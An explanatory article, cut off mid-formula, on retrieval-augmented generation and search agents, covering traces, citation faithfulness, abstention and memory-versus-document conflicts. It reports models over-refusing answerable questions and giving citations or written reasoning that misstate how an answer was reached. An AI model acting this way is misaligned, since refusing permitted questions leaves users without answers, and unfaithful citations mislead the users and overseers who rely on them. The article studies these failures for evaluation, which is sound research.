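# Retrieval-augmented generation and unfaithful traces in AI agents

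## How a retrieval agent works and what its trace records

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which software fetches documents for a question and places them in a language model's input, so that the model can use them to answer. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Whatever it can state without a document comes from its weights, the numbers set by training, and is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They argued for it partly because people can inspect and replace a collection of documents but cannot easily revise what a network has stored in its weights.

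Many current systems also leave the searching to a search agent, a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer. Each run produces a trace, which records the model's written thoughts, its queries and other actions, the text returned, and the answer with its citations. People read traces to find out where an answer came from, but they easily confuse whether a source supports a claim with whether the agent used that source to reach it.

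For example, a shop might run an assistant for its customers. From memory, the assistant's model would answer that customers have 30 days to return goods. The shop's policy page gives 14 days for laptops and 30 for everything else. A customer asks how long she has to return a laptop.

### From documents to a prompt

Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into passages. For *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each. If a cut separates the shop's rule on laptops from its rule on everything else, the model may receive the general rule without the exception.

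A retriever then ranks the passages against the question. The classical way is to count shared words, and the usual formula is BM25, which *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) gives in this form (with q for the question and p for a passage):

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

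The sum runs over the words t of the question, and f(t,p) is the number of times t occurs in the passage. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Each repetition of a word raises the score by less than the one before, and the constant k₁ sets how quickly the increases shrink. The constant b sets how heavily the formula penalises a passage whose length |p| exceeds the average, avgdl. A word that does not occur in the passage adds nothing, so the customer's "send back" does not raise the policy page's score if the page only uses "return".

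Vector similarity gets round this. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a list of numbers (768 of them in the system of Karpukhin and colleagues), and the retriever compares the lists with a dot product, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Here E_Q encodes questions and E_P encodes passages. Some systems also divide by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine similarity. Training moves a question's vector towards the vectors of passages that answer it and away from those of other passages. The 2020 paper gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage that calls Sauron a "villain" answers it, but a word-matching system would have trouble finding that passage. The method is practical for millions of passages because software can compute all the passage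 vectors in advance and encode only the question when it comes in. A system can also add the two scores together, with a constant to balance them.

Neither score measures whether a passage is true. An old copy of the returns policy that differs only in its numbers would rank about as high as the current one.

From the ranking the retriever keeps the top k passages, where k is small. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 in training. They wrote the whole procedure as a probability:

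$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

In this formula, x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. The term p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives passage z for this question, computed from the dot product. The term p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator, the language model that writes the answer, produces y given the question and that one passage. Multiplying the two terms for each passage and adding the results gives the overall probability of the answer. In principle the sum covers every passage in the collection, but in practice it covers only the top k, so the result is an approximation.

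Suppose the retriever gives the policy page a weight of 0.8 and a magazine article about electronics shops a weight of 0.2. The generator writes "14 days" with probability 0.9 when given the page and 0.1 when given the article. The overall probability of "14 days" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Lewis and colleagues also built a variant that computes this sum separately for each token, so that one sentence can draw on several passages. In both versions, they trained the generator and the retriever's question encoder together on pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which passage was correct.

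The formula doesn't require p(y|x,z) to depend on z. If the generator writes "30 days" with probability 0.95 whichever passage it is given, the total is also 0.95, because the retriever's weights add up to one. In that case, retrieval happened but didn't affect the answer.

Current systems usually skip the weighted sum and place the passages in the prompt. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) dates an early step in this direction to 2021, when a system called FiD gave the generator all its passages together. In the typical pipeline, as *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a search engine fetches text for the question, software joins that text to the question, and the model writes the answer. This is simpler and lets the model combine passages freely, but it removes the separate term for each passage, so the calculation no longer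 contains even a rough figure for how much the policy page counted relative to the magazine article.

### The search agent's loop

One round of retrieval is not enough when the right query depends on what an earlier search found. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. In their Wikipedia set-up, the model could search for an entity, look up a string within a page, or finish with an answer. An observation is the text the environment sends back. A thought only adds to the text from which the model writes its next step, without affecting the environment. Thoughts are a form of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.

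Search-R1 uses the loop to train models, and its procedure shows which parts of a trace the model writes and which the software adds. The model writes until it completes a search query or an answer, each marked by its own pair of tags. If it has written a query, the software extracts it, runs the search, and inserts the results into the text between separate tags. The model then continues from the longer text. The run ends when the model gives an answer or the agent reaches its limit on actions. If the model stops without producing a query or an answer, the software inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader of the trace would naturally mistake this line for the model's own reflection.

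In a good run on the laptop question, the model writes that it needs the shop's returns policy and issues the query "laptop return period". The software pastes in the policy page. The model writes that laptops have their own limit and answers "14 days", citing the page.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) divide such a run into four kinds of block (thought, query, retrieved text and answer). They check whether each query follows from the thought before it and whether the next thought uses what the search returned. They call these properties faithfulness, but step consistency is a safer name, because a thought can fit the retrieved text without having influenced the answer.

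### What the software logs and what the model writes

| Part of the trace | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The model | The model wrote these words at this point in the run |
| Query or other action | The model writes it, software carries it out | This search ran, or this page opened |
| Retrieved text | The search tool | This text entered the model's input |
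| Answer | The model | The agent made this claim |
| Citation | The model, or a separate step after the answer | The claim carries a pointer to this source |

The log of a search is evidence that the search happened. The software can also confirm that the model produced a thought or a citation, but not that it is accurate. Yao and colleagues listed two advantages of ReAct: people can distinguish the model's internal knowledge from outside information, and they can inspect its thoughts to see the basis of its decisions. The format does separate observations from thoughts. But a thought that contains "30 days" doesn't show whether the number came from the page or from memory. Inspecting thoughts to find the basis of a decision also assumes that the thoughts report that basis, and establishing this requires experiments.

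Commercial services keep a similar record. According to OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool, a response includes an entry for each search call, which records whether the model ran a search, opened a page, or searched within a page. The answer carries inline citations, and a developer can also request the complete list of web addresses that the model "consulted", which is often longer than the list of citations. This list shows only that the tool retrieved those pages, since a page can be in the model's input without affecting the answer. The model chooses whether to search, so a run may contain no searches. In the deep research mode that Microsoft documents, by contrast, the model opens many pages over several minutes before it writes a report with many citations.

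A stored trace may omit some of what the run contained. In OpenAI's interface, the search results and the list of sources are optional, and one option for the model's reasoning is an encrypted copy, which software can pass back to the model in a later turn but a person cannot read. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs. Its *Gen AI* defines fields for the query text, the retrieved documents, the arguments and results of tool calls, the messages in and out, and the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning. But the query and the documents are opt-in under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the recommended minimum for each document is an identifier and a relevance score. A log could follow these conventions and record only that document 123 was retrieved with a score of 0.95. If the shop has since rewritten its policy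 page, nobody can use that log to recover the text the assistant saw.

### True, supported and faithful

An answer is true if it matches the world, which for the shop means the period it will actually honour. A claim is supported if a given source states or implies it. Many papers call this groundedness, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that many also call it "answer faithfulness". In the stricter sense that matters for traces, a citation or a piece of reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer.

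If the agent answers "14" for a laptop and cites the policy page, the answer is supported. It is also true as long as the page is current. If the shop cut the period to seven days yesterday and the retriever still has the old page, the answer is false but still supported, because support depends only on whether the text backs the claim.

If the agent answers "30" for a laptop and cites that page, its answer is unsupported. A careful reader can catch the error by opening the page, but can't tell from the page how the error happened. The model may have relied on its memory, or it may have taken the number from the line about everything else. If the shop does accept laptops for 30 days and never updated its website, the answer is true but still unsupported.

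The hard case is a customer who asks about headphones. The assistant answers "30" and cites the page. The page gives 30 days for everything except laptops, so the answer is correct and the page supports it. But the model would also have answered "30" without the page. To find out whether the page produced the answer, someone has to edit it to give 21 days for everything except laptops, then ask again. If the answer changes to "21", it depends on the page. If it stays "30", the page did not produce it, and the citation is unfaithful even though the original answer was correct. The formal definition of Wallat and colleagues likewise requires the cited document both to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it.

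Editing the page is a better test than deleting it. A model that follows the page when it is available may still answer "30" from memory when it is missing, so an unchanged answer after deletion does not show that the model had ignored the page.

The source of a correct answer matters because the policy can change. Customers and the shop's manager will see the citation and assume that the answer follows the policy. If the shop actually changes the period to 21 days next month, an assistant that was answering from memory all along will keep answering "30" and citing the page.

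### Rewards, entailment models and judges

How developers train and check these agents bears on which of the three properties they get. An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In Search-R1 it is an exact match between the agent's answer and a reference answer:

$$r(x,y)=\mathrm{EM}(a_{\mathrm{pred}},a_{\mathrm{gold}})$$

Here y is the whole run, a_pred is the answer that software extracts from it, and a_gold is the reference answer. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved text out of the training objective, so training adjusts only what the model writes. This includes its thoughts and queries, but they receive no score of their own. An assistant that searches, ignores the page and answers "30" for headphones from memory gets the same reward as if it had read the number off the page.

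An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that labels whether one text implies another. It is the usual tool for checking citations, with the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. A judge is any language model or smaller classifier that scores another system's output or trace. For instance, Zhou and colleagues gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of retrieved text and the thought that followed, and asked it to answer yes or no whether the thought was grounded in the text.

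Tools of this kind compare texts, so they are suited to checking support and step consistency. Faithfulness is harder for them to judge. In the headphones example, the model might take "30" from the page or from memory, and the two traces can match word for word, including the citation. A judge that receives only the trace has no basis for scoring them differently. It would also need the run with the edited page.

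## What retrieval changes in an agent's behaviour

Retrieval usually makes a language model's answers more accurate. It also changes the model's written reasoning and how often it abstains, or declines to answer because the evidence is insufficient. The written reasoning tends to improve when the model is given the right documents. The effect on abstention depends on how much of the answer the documents contain, and documents that contain only part of it cause the most problems.

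### Correct answers with flawed steps

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) examined 10,734 traces from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, three small models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages) and ARC (school science). Each model answered about 298 questions from each dataset under each of four conditions. In the baseline, it reasoned step by step without help. In the retrieval condition, it also received relevant text. The other two changed only the instructions. In one, the model was told to review its reasoning for flaws after solving the problem, and in the other, it was told to verify each step before going on.

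Language models acting as judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The score of a trace with n steps is the average of its step scores s:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

Advani calls this the Reasoning Integrity Score and counts a trace as flawed if it scores below 0.8. A four-step trace with one wrong step scores 0.75 and fails, while a five-step trace with one scores exactly 0.8 and passes. Advani tried cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms.

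Between 50 and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with a flawed trace:

| Dataset | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.8% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |
| ARC | 61.4% | 47.0% | 45.8% |
| Average of the three | 69.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |

To illustrate the problem, Advani imagines a model that has to find 15% of 80. It writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then that 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The two errors might cancel by chance, but it is more likely that the model didn't get 12 from the written steps. A low score therefore shows that the steps are flawed, but not that the model relied on them, so "right for the wrong reasons" goes beyond what Advani measured.

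Retrieval raised the scores on two of the three datasets. Advani reports the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.23 to 0.43 on the mathematics problems, 0.51 to 0.93 on HotpotQA, and about zero on ARC. The two instructions to check the work mostly lowered scores, with an average change of −0.14 for self-critique and −0.15 for the instruction to verify each step. Advani suggests that models of this size, when told to criticise their reasoning, produce text that looks like criticism and introduce new errors. Advani doesn't claim that this holds for larger models.

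### What the error figures show

Advani also sorted 1,000 flawed steps by type of error. In the baseline, 60.3% were calculation errors, 25.2% were hallucinations (steps with invented information) and 14.3% were logical leaps. With retrieval, the shares were 52.7%, 29.7% and 17.6%. Retrieval did not necessarily make the models invent more, although Advani describes the change as a trade-off. These are shares of the errors, so when the share of calculation errors falls, the combined share of the other two has to rise.

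Hallucinations made up a larger share of flawed steps with retrieval (about 29.7%, up from 25.2%), but Advani doesn't report how many flawed steps each condition produced, so the number of hallucinations may have risen or fallen. Suppose the baseline produced 1,000 flawed steps, of which 252 were hallucinations. With retrieval, there would be 238 hallucinations if the total fell to 800, but 267 if it fell only to 900. Retrieval would have to cut the total by more than about 15% to reduce the number of hallucinations. "Calculation error" is a broad category here, because it includes misapplied facts as well as wrong arithmetic.

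The largest limitation of the result is that the models were given reference text directly, without a search engine. For HotpotQA, they received the sentences that support the answer. For the other two datasets, according to the paper's appendix, they received a reference breakdown of the solution. Advani acknowledges that this gives an upper bound on the benefit and that a real retriever, which also returns irrelevant passages, may help less. Even with perfect text, the gain was smaller where models misapplied more of the facts they were given.

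Some of the improvement may also come from how the steps were scored. According to the prompt in the appendix, the judge checked whether the context supported each step, but only the model in the retrieval condition had read that context. A baseline step that stated a true fact from memory could fail because the context didn't mention it, while a model with the context could pass by repeating it.

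Advani also describes the scoring in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the judges are GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they give each step one of three scores. In the appendix, the judges are DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and they answer yes or no. On 500 steps the judges agreed well beyond chance (Fleiss' κ = 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they may have made the same mistakes. It seems safe to say that many correct answers came with bad written steps, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

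Because language-model judges are slow, Advani trained a small neural network to predict which traces they would mark as flawed. Its inputs are seven simple features, such as the number of steps and the length of the trace, and a list of 384 numbers that represents the text. None of the listed features compares a step with a document. Advani trained the network on 80% of the traces and tested it on the rest. The judges had marked 88% of the traces it flagged as flawed, and it caught 87% of all the traces they had marked. It takes 5 to 10 milliseconds per trace, about a hundred times faster than a judge. That may be useful for choosing which traces a person should read, but the network learned to reproduce the judges' verdicts, including their mistakes.

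### Whether the passages suffice

In all of Advani's retrieval conditions, the supplied text contained what the model needed, but real searches often return text that doesn't. Suppose the customer asks about headphones and the shop's assistant retrieves only the line about laptops. The line is on the right subject and comes from the right page, but it doesn't answer her question.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define this distinction in *Sufficient Context*. Passages give sufficient context for a question if some answer to it is plausible given the information in them. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

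Like support, sufficiency doesn't require the passages to be true. Unlike an entailment check on a finished claim, it also doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult cases by hand and then tested automatic methods on them. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels in 93% of cases. An entailment model matched them in 82.6%, even though it was given the reference answer.

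In the same study, models abstained less often when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when the retrieved text contains the answer. But in many cases where the passages were insufficient, the models gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In MuSiQue, one of the study's datasets, which consists of questions that take several steps to answer, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context.

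Making the system decline whenever the context is insufficient would lose correct answers, because the models were right on 35 to 62% of those questions. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from memory. For example, one question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages list the actresses but not their roles, so the model has to supply the role from memory. A citation to those passages would support only part of the answer.

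Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of error, and the system declined to answer when that risk was too high. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10%. The researchers also trained models on examples whose answer was "I don't know". This often increased the share of correct answers, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

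### Newer models and emptier pages

The models in that comparison date from 2024. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drawback when models can search. Search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but reduced accuracy at abstaining on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The loss was greatest for questions that leave out necessary information. For example, if a customer asks "How long do I have to return it?" without naming the product, a search will find many return periods but won't show which one applies. More reasoning before the answer also improved answers and worsened abstention. Many models kept searching on questions that no search could settle, a problem that grows in long research runs.

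Agents overestimate their accuracy more when they use search. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) offers a hypothesis about why, comparing search with tools that run code. Faulty code often produces an error message, which signals to the agent that something is wrong. A web search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, so the agent gets no comparable signal and may treat the presence of results as a reason to trust its answer.

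Other experiments found the opposite effect. For *CLADE* (2026), researchers gave models with 7 to 8 billion weights either a page that was silent on the answer or a page that gave only its general category. The second kind of page might establish that a patient has a bacterial pneumonia without naming the bacterium. The models abstained at these rates:

| Model | Silent page | Page with only the category |
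|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| Granite | 75.0% | 43.3% |

Many of the extra answers were wrong. When the page named the answer, 83.7 to 95.0% of the models' answers were correct, but when it gave only the category, 45.5 to 59.4% were correct.

More surprisingly, both kinds of page made the three models abstain more often, on average, than they did with no page. A silent page raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points, and a page with only the category raised it by 14.7. However, Qwen2.5-7B declined the category questions less often even without a page, and once the researchers allowed for this, the gap between the two kinds of page almost disappeared for that model.

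Newer models can also become too cautious with retrieval. In *MuninAI* (2026), software placed the five best-ranked abstracts in the prompt before each question, and all three models did worse than with no documents. The scores of Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 fell by 0.211 and 0.176. When the relevant document was missing from the five, these models concluded that the information was unavailable and declined to answer, although they could sometimes have answered from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, fell by 0.306 because it stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

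These results are compatible if the content of the passages matters more than their presence. A model has reason to decline when a page plainly lacks the answer, but it can guess from a page that contains half the answer or something close to it. Instructions also affect how often models abstain. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three older GPT models on 50 items, 40 of which they should have declined. Without instructions, they abstained on 30 to 50% of the items. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, they did so on 76 to 82%, close to the ideal of 80%. The sample is small, and the instruction also made two of the models decline one of the ten answerable items. Still, the effect is large enough to make abstention rates hard to compare across studies with different prompts.

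Instructing a model to abstain is less likely to help when the passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that prompting failed to make small models abstain when researchers replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible false one. Such a passage is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. To abstain, a model would have to detect that the passage conflicts with its memory, and models differ in how they weigh the two.

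Models also decline questions that they could answer from the passages. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained at a rate of 25.9%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same caution helped Claude Sonnet 4 when sources contradicted each other. It detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest. GPT-5's low rate did not carry over to *Less but Sufficient* (2026), which includes puzzles about family relationships. When the supplied facts were enough to work out the answer, GPT-5 still declined 32.3% of the puzzles if it reasoned first and 17.3% if it did not. More reasoning increased abstention here, whereas in *Over-Searching* it made models worse at abstaining when they should. When no answer followed from the facts in *Less but Sufficient*, language models still answered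 25 to 43% of the time.

### A signal that does not reach the answer

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still hold information that the question is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for it in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a number to every token it could write next. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest number among tokens that would begin an ordinary answer, and subtracted the highest among tokens that would begin a refusal such as "I don't know":

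$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in\mathcal{C}}z_t(x)-\max_{t\in\mathcal{A}}z_t(x)$$

Here x is the input, z is the number for each token t, C is the set of tokens that begin an answer, and A is the set that begin a refusal. If the difference is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41%. The test questions included MuSiQue items with a supporting document removed, which resembles a search that found only some of what the agent needed. But the difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, even when it stayed positive. A randomly chosen answerable question has a larger difference than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time.

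Nguyen and colleagues then found that a small group of components in each network, typically about 5%, shapes this decision. Those in earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in later layers push towards a refusal but are often too weak to reverse the earlier push. A small classifier using these components made the decision correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning. None of this activity appears in a trace, so a person who reads a fluent answer to an unanswerable question can't tell that the model came close to declining.

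### Partial evidence and confidence

*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that one confirmed fact can make a model more confident in a wrong answer than no confirmed facts. The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 160 three-step MuSiQue questions. The model received five retrieved passages and then zero, one, two or three correct intermediate answers. The headline score rose from 0.613 with no intermediate answers to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

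These numbers are easy to misread as error rates. To compute them, Lathkar divided the questions into two groups, according to whether a more elaborate system, which also searches a graph of extracted facts, gave a better answer than ordinary retrieval. The score is the probability that a random question from the group where the elaborate system did better (q₁) received a more confident answer than a random question from the other group (q₀):

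$$\mathrm{PHC}=P\big(\mathrm{conf}(q_1)>\mathrm{conf}(q_0)\big)$$

A score of 0.5 means confidence does not help predict which group a question belongs to. A score above 0.5 means the model tended to sound more confident on the questions where ordinary retrieval did worse. Software estimated confidence from the wording of each answer, mainly hedging phrases and specific names.

The design doesn't rule out a more innocent explanation for the rise. Lathkar formed the groups from the answers given without extra facts and kept those groups fixed. With one more fact, the model may answer some of the difficult questions correctly. Its surer tone would then be justified, but the score would still go up. The significance tests compare each score with 0.5, so they don't establish that the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is statistically significant.

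The rise also depends on the confidence measure, the model and the questions. When Lathkar scored the same Claude Sonnet answers with a fuller measure of confidence, the first fact lowered the score from 0.616 to 0.589. Claude Haiku's score peaked at two facts on one measure and at one fact on the other, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no rise. On questions with four steps, where the paper's theory predicts a smaller rise, the score fell from 0.672 to 0.649. The theory also predicts a rise after the first search round in an agent that searches repeatedly, but a test with GPT-4o didn't find one. The basic pattern without extra facts was weak on a second sample of 200 questions, scoring 0.531, compared with 0.702 on the original set. Lathkar attributes this to the very short reference answers in the second sample, which make the groups less reliable. The idea is worth testing further, but these results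 don't support a general law.

Joren and colleagues suggest that models abstain less because any context makes them more confident. One of Lathkar's checks bears on this suggestion by comparing the confidence of answers with and without the retrieved passages. On questions where the elaborate system did better than ordinary retrieval, average confidence fell from 0.882 without passages to 0.611 with them. On the others, it fell from 0.866 to 0.522. Passages made the model sound less confident in both groups, but because the drop was smaller where ordinary retrieval did worse, retrieval still raised Lathkar's score.

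Both studies found that models often answer when they lack a necessary fact, and that retrieval doesn't always prevent this. They differ on how retrieved text affects confidence, partly because Joren and colleagues counted decisions to answer or abstain, while Lathkar measured how firmly the answers were worded. Both sets of figures could hold if a model given passages answers more questions but hedges more in each answer. Lathkar's check casts doubt on the suggested cause, at least for this model and these questions. Some of the drop in measured confidence may also come from phrasing, because one version of the measure counts "based on the context" as a sign of uncertainty, and a model is unlikely to write those words unless it has been given a context.

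## When a model answers from memory despite the retrieved text

A knowledge conflict arises when a retrieved passage and a model's memory give different answers to the same question. In the shop example, the assistant's memory gives 30 days for a laptop and the policy page gives 14, and the customer needs the answer from the page. Models need to follow documents because facts change after training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a football example in *Memory vs. Context*. Argentina were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match needs a document to name the current champions. But documents can be wrong, and attackers can plant false ones, so a model that always followed the page would fail too.

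### The standard conflict experiment

To test whether a model follows its memory or the retrieved text, researchers first ask it a question without documents and record its answer. They then supply a passage that gives a different answer, ask again, and count how often the model switches. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They took pages that contained the correct answer and altered that answer by set amounts, for example by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 or replacing names with similar, invented or comical ones. They also tested the unaltered pages, so the results cover cases where only the page was right as well as cases where only the model's memory was right.

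| Model | Memory right, page wrong: followed the page | Memory wrong, page right: kept to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when the page had the right one. They were much more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one from the page. The paper's abstract gives a figure of more than 60% for this, but only the two GPT models did it that often.

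The models followed the page less often when they had been confident beforehand. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Implausible pages also had less influence. In one example, the correct maximum dose of a drug was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 from memory. It answered 30 when the page gave 30 and 45 when the page gave 45, but went back to 20 when the page gave 300. It was right to reject a tenfold overdose, even though 20 was also wrong. An agent that overrides its source is not always malfunctioning, but if it cites that source for the answer it gave from memory, the citation is false.

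Wu and colleagues also added four more documents to each question. When GPT-4o's memory was right and the page was wrong, it followed the page 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. It also followed correct pages slightly less often, 86.8% of the time instead of 90.3%. Claude Opus had a larger drop on correct pages, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

They then tested a simple correction that compares the model's confidence with and without the page and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut errors caused by wrong pages by about two thirds. But it also made the model give wrong answers from memory about four times as often. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset contains far more wrong pages than a normal collection would. In a shop whose pages are mostly correct, the same correction could cause more errors than it prevents, because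 a model with high confidence in "30 days" would give that answer instead of the one on the laptop page.

### Newer models and the wording of the question

More recent models follow a single document even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about the director, author or genre of a work. Before each question, the models were given one sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

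The models followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer and the next message told them that a new source disagreed. In this version, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the earlier commitment, but the second message also warned the model of a disagreement, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. If commitment is the cause, a search agent that writes a guess in its first thought may be harder to correct than one that searches first, though the experiment didn't include search agents.

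Models were less likely to abandon an answer they had committed to when it concerned a well-known fact. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned its answer on 84.6% of questions about obscure subjects, but on 53.8% of those about popular ones. The instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they followed it nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

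Jeripity Venkata also offers a possible explanation for why two earlier studies got different results. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models ignored a contradicting passage about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models accepted one about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues had swapped one name in an existing passage, which left other details that fitted only the original name. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer. On this account, the models in the 2021 study were reacting to inconsistencies within the passages.

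Fouilhé and colleagues tested how stable such results are, using 31 open models from four families. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers. This is partly because some of the smallest models couldn't name the author of any book in the test without help, so when they repeated the false author, they had no remembered author to give instead.

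The wording of the question could matter more than the model. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. Placing 128 irrelevant tokens about plant cells between a false statement and the question increased how often a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters followed the statement, from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler sometimes reduced that rate by as much as 38.8 points. A percentage for how often a model ignores its documents is therefore of little use without the prompt that produced it.

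The first step of the experiment, recording what the model remembers, can also miss conflicting facts that the model has learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, distinguishes conflicts between memory and context from conflicts within memory, which come from contradictory training data. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that four open-weight models sometimes preferred an outdated fact despite having stored the newer one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81% of those cases. If the shop's assistant learned both an old and a new returns policy in training, its answer without documents shows only the one it prefers. A page that contradicts that answer may still match the other policy.

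### Copied text and stored facts

One proposed explanation for the conflict between memory and retrieved text is that two kinds of component in the network compete. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at that position. Researchers think the feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers from which the model computes the next token.

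*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) proposes that a model contradicts its documents when certain "copying heads" fail to carry over the retrieved information and feed-forward networks in late layers add too much from memory. In the laptop example, the copying heads would push the answer towards "14" and the feed-forward networks would push it towards "30".

They measured each side with a score. For an attention head, they took the 10% of retrieved tokens to which it attends most, averaged the vectors that represent those tokens in the last layer, and compared the average e with the vector x of the token the model has just written:

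$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{e\cdot x}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

A high score means that the new token resembles the text to which the head attended. For a feed-forward network, they converted the residual stream into next-token probabilities q just before and just after the network adds its output, and measured the difference:

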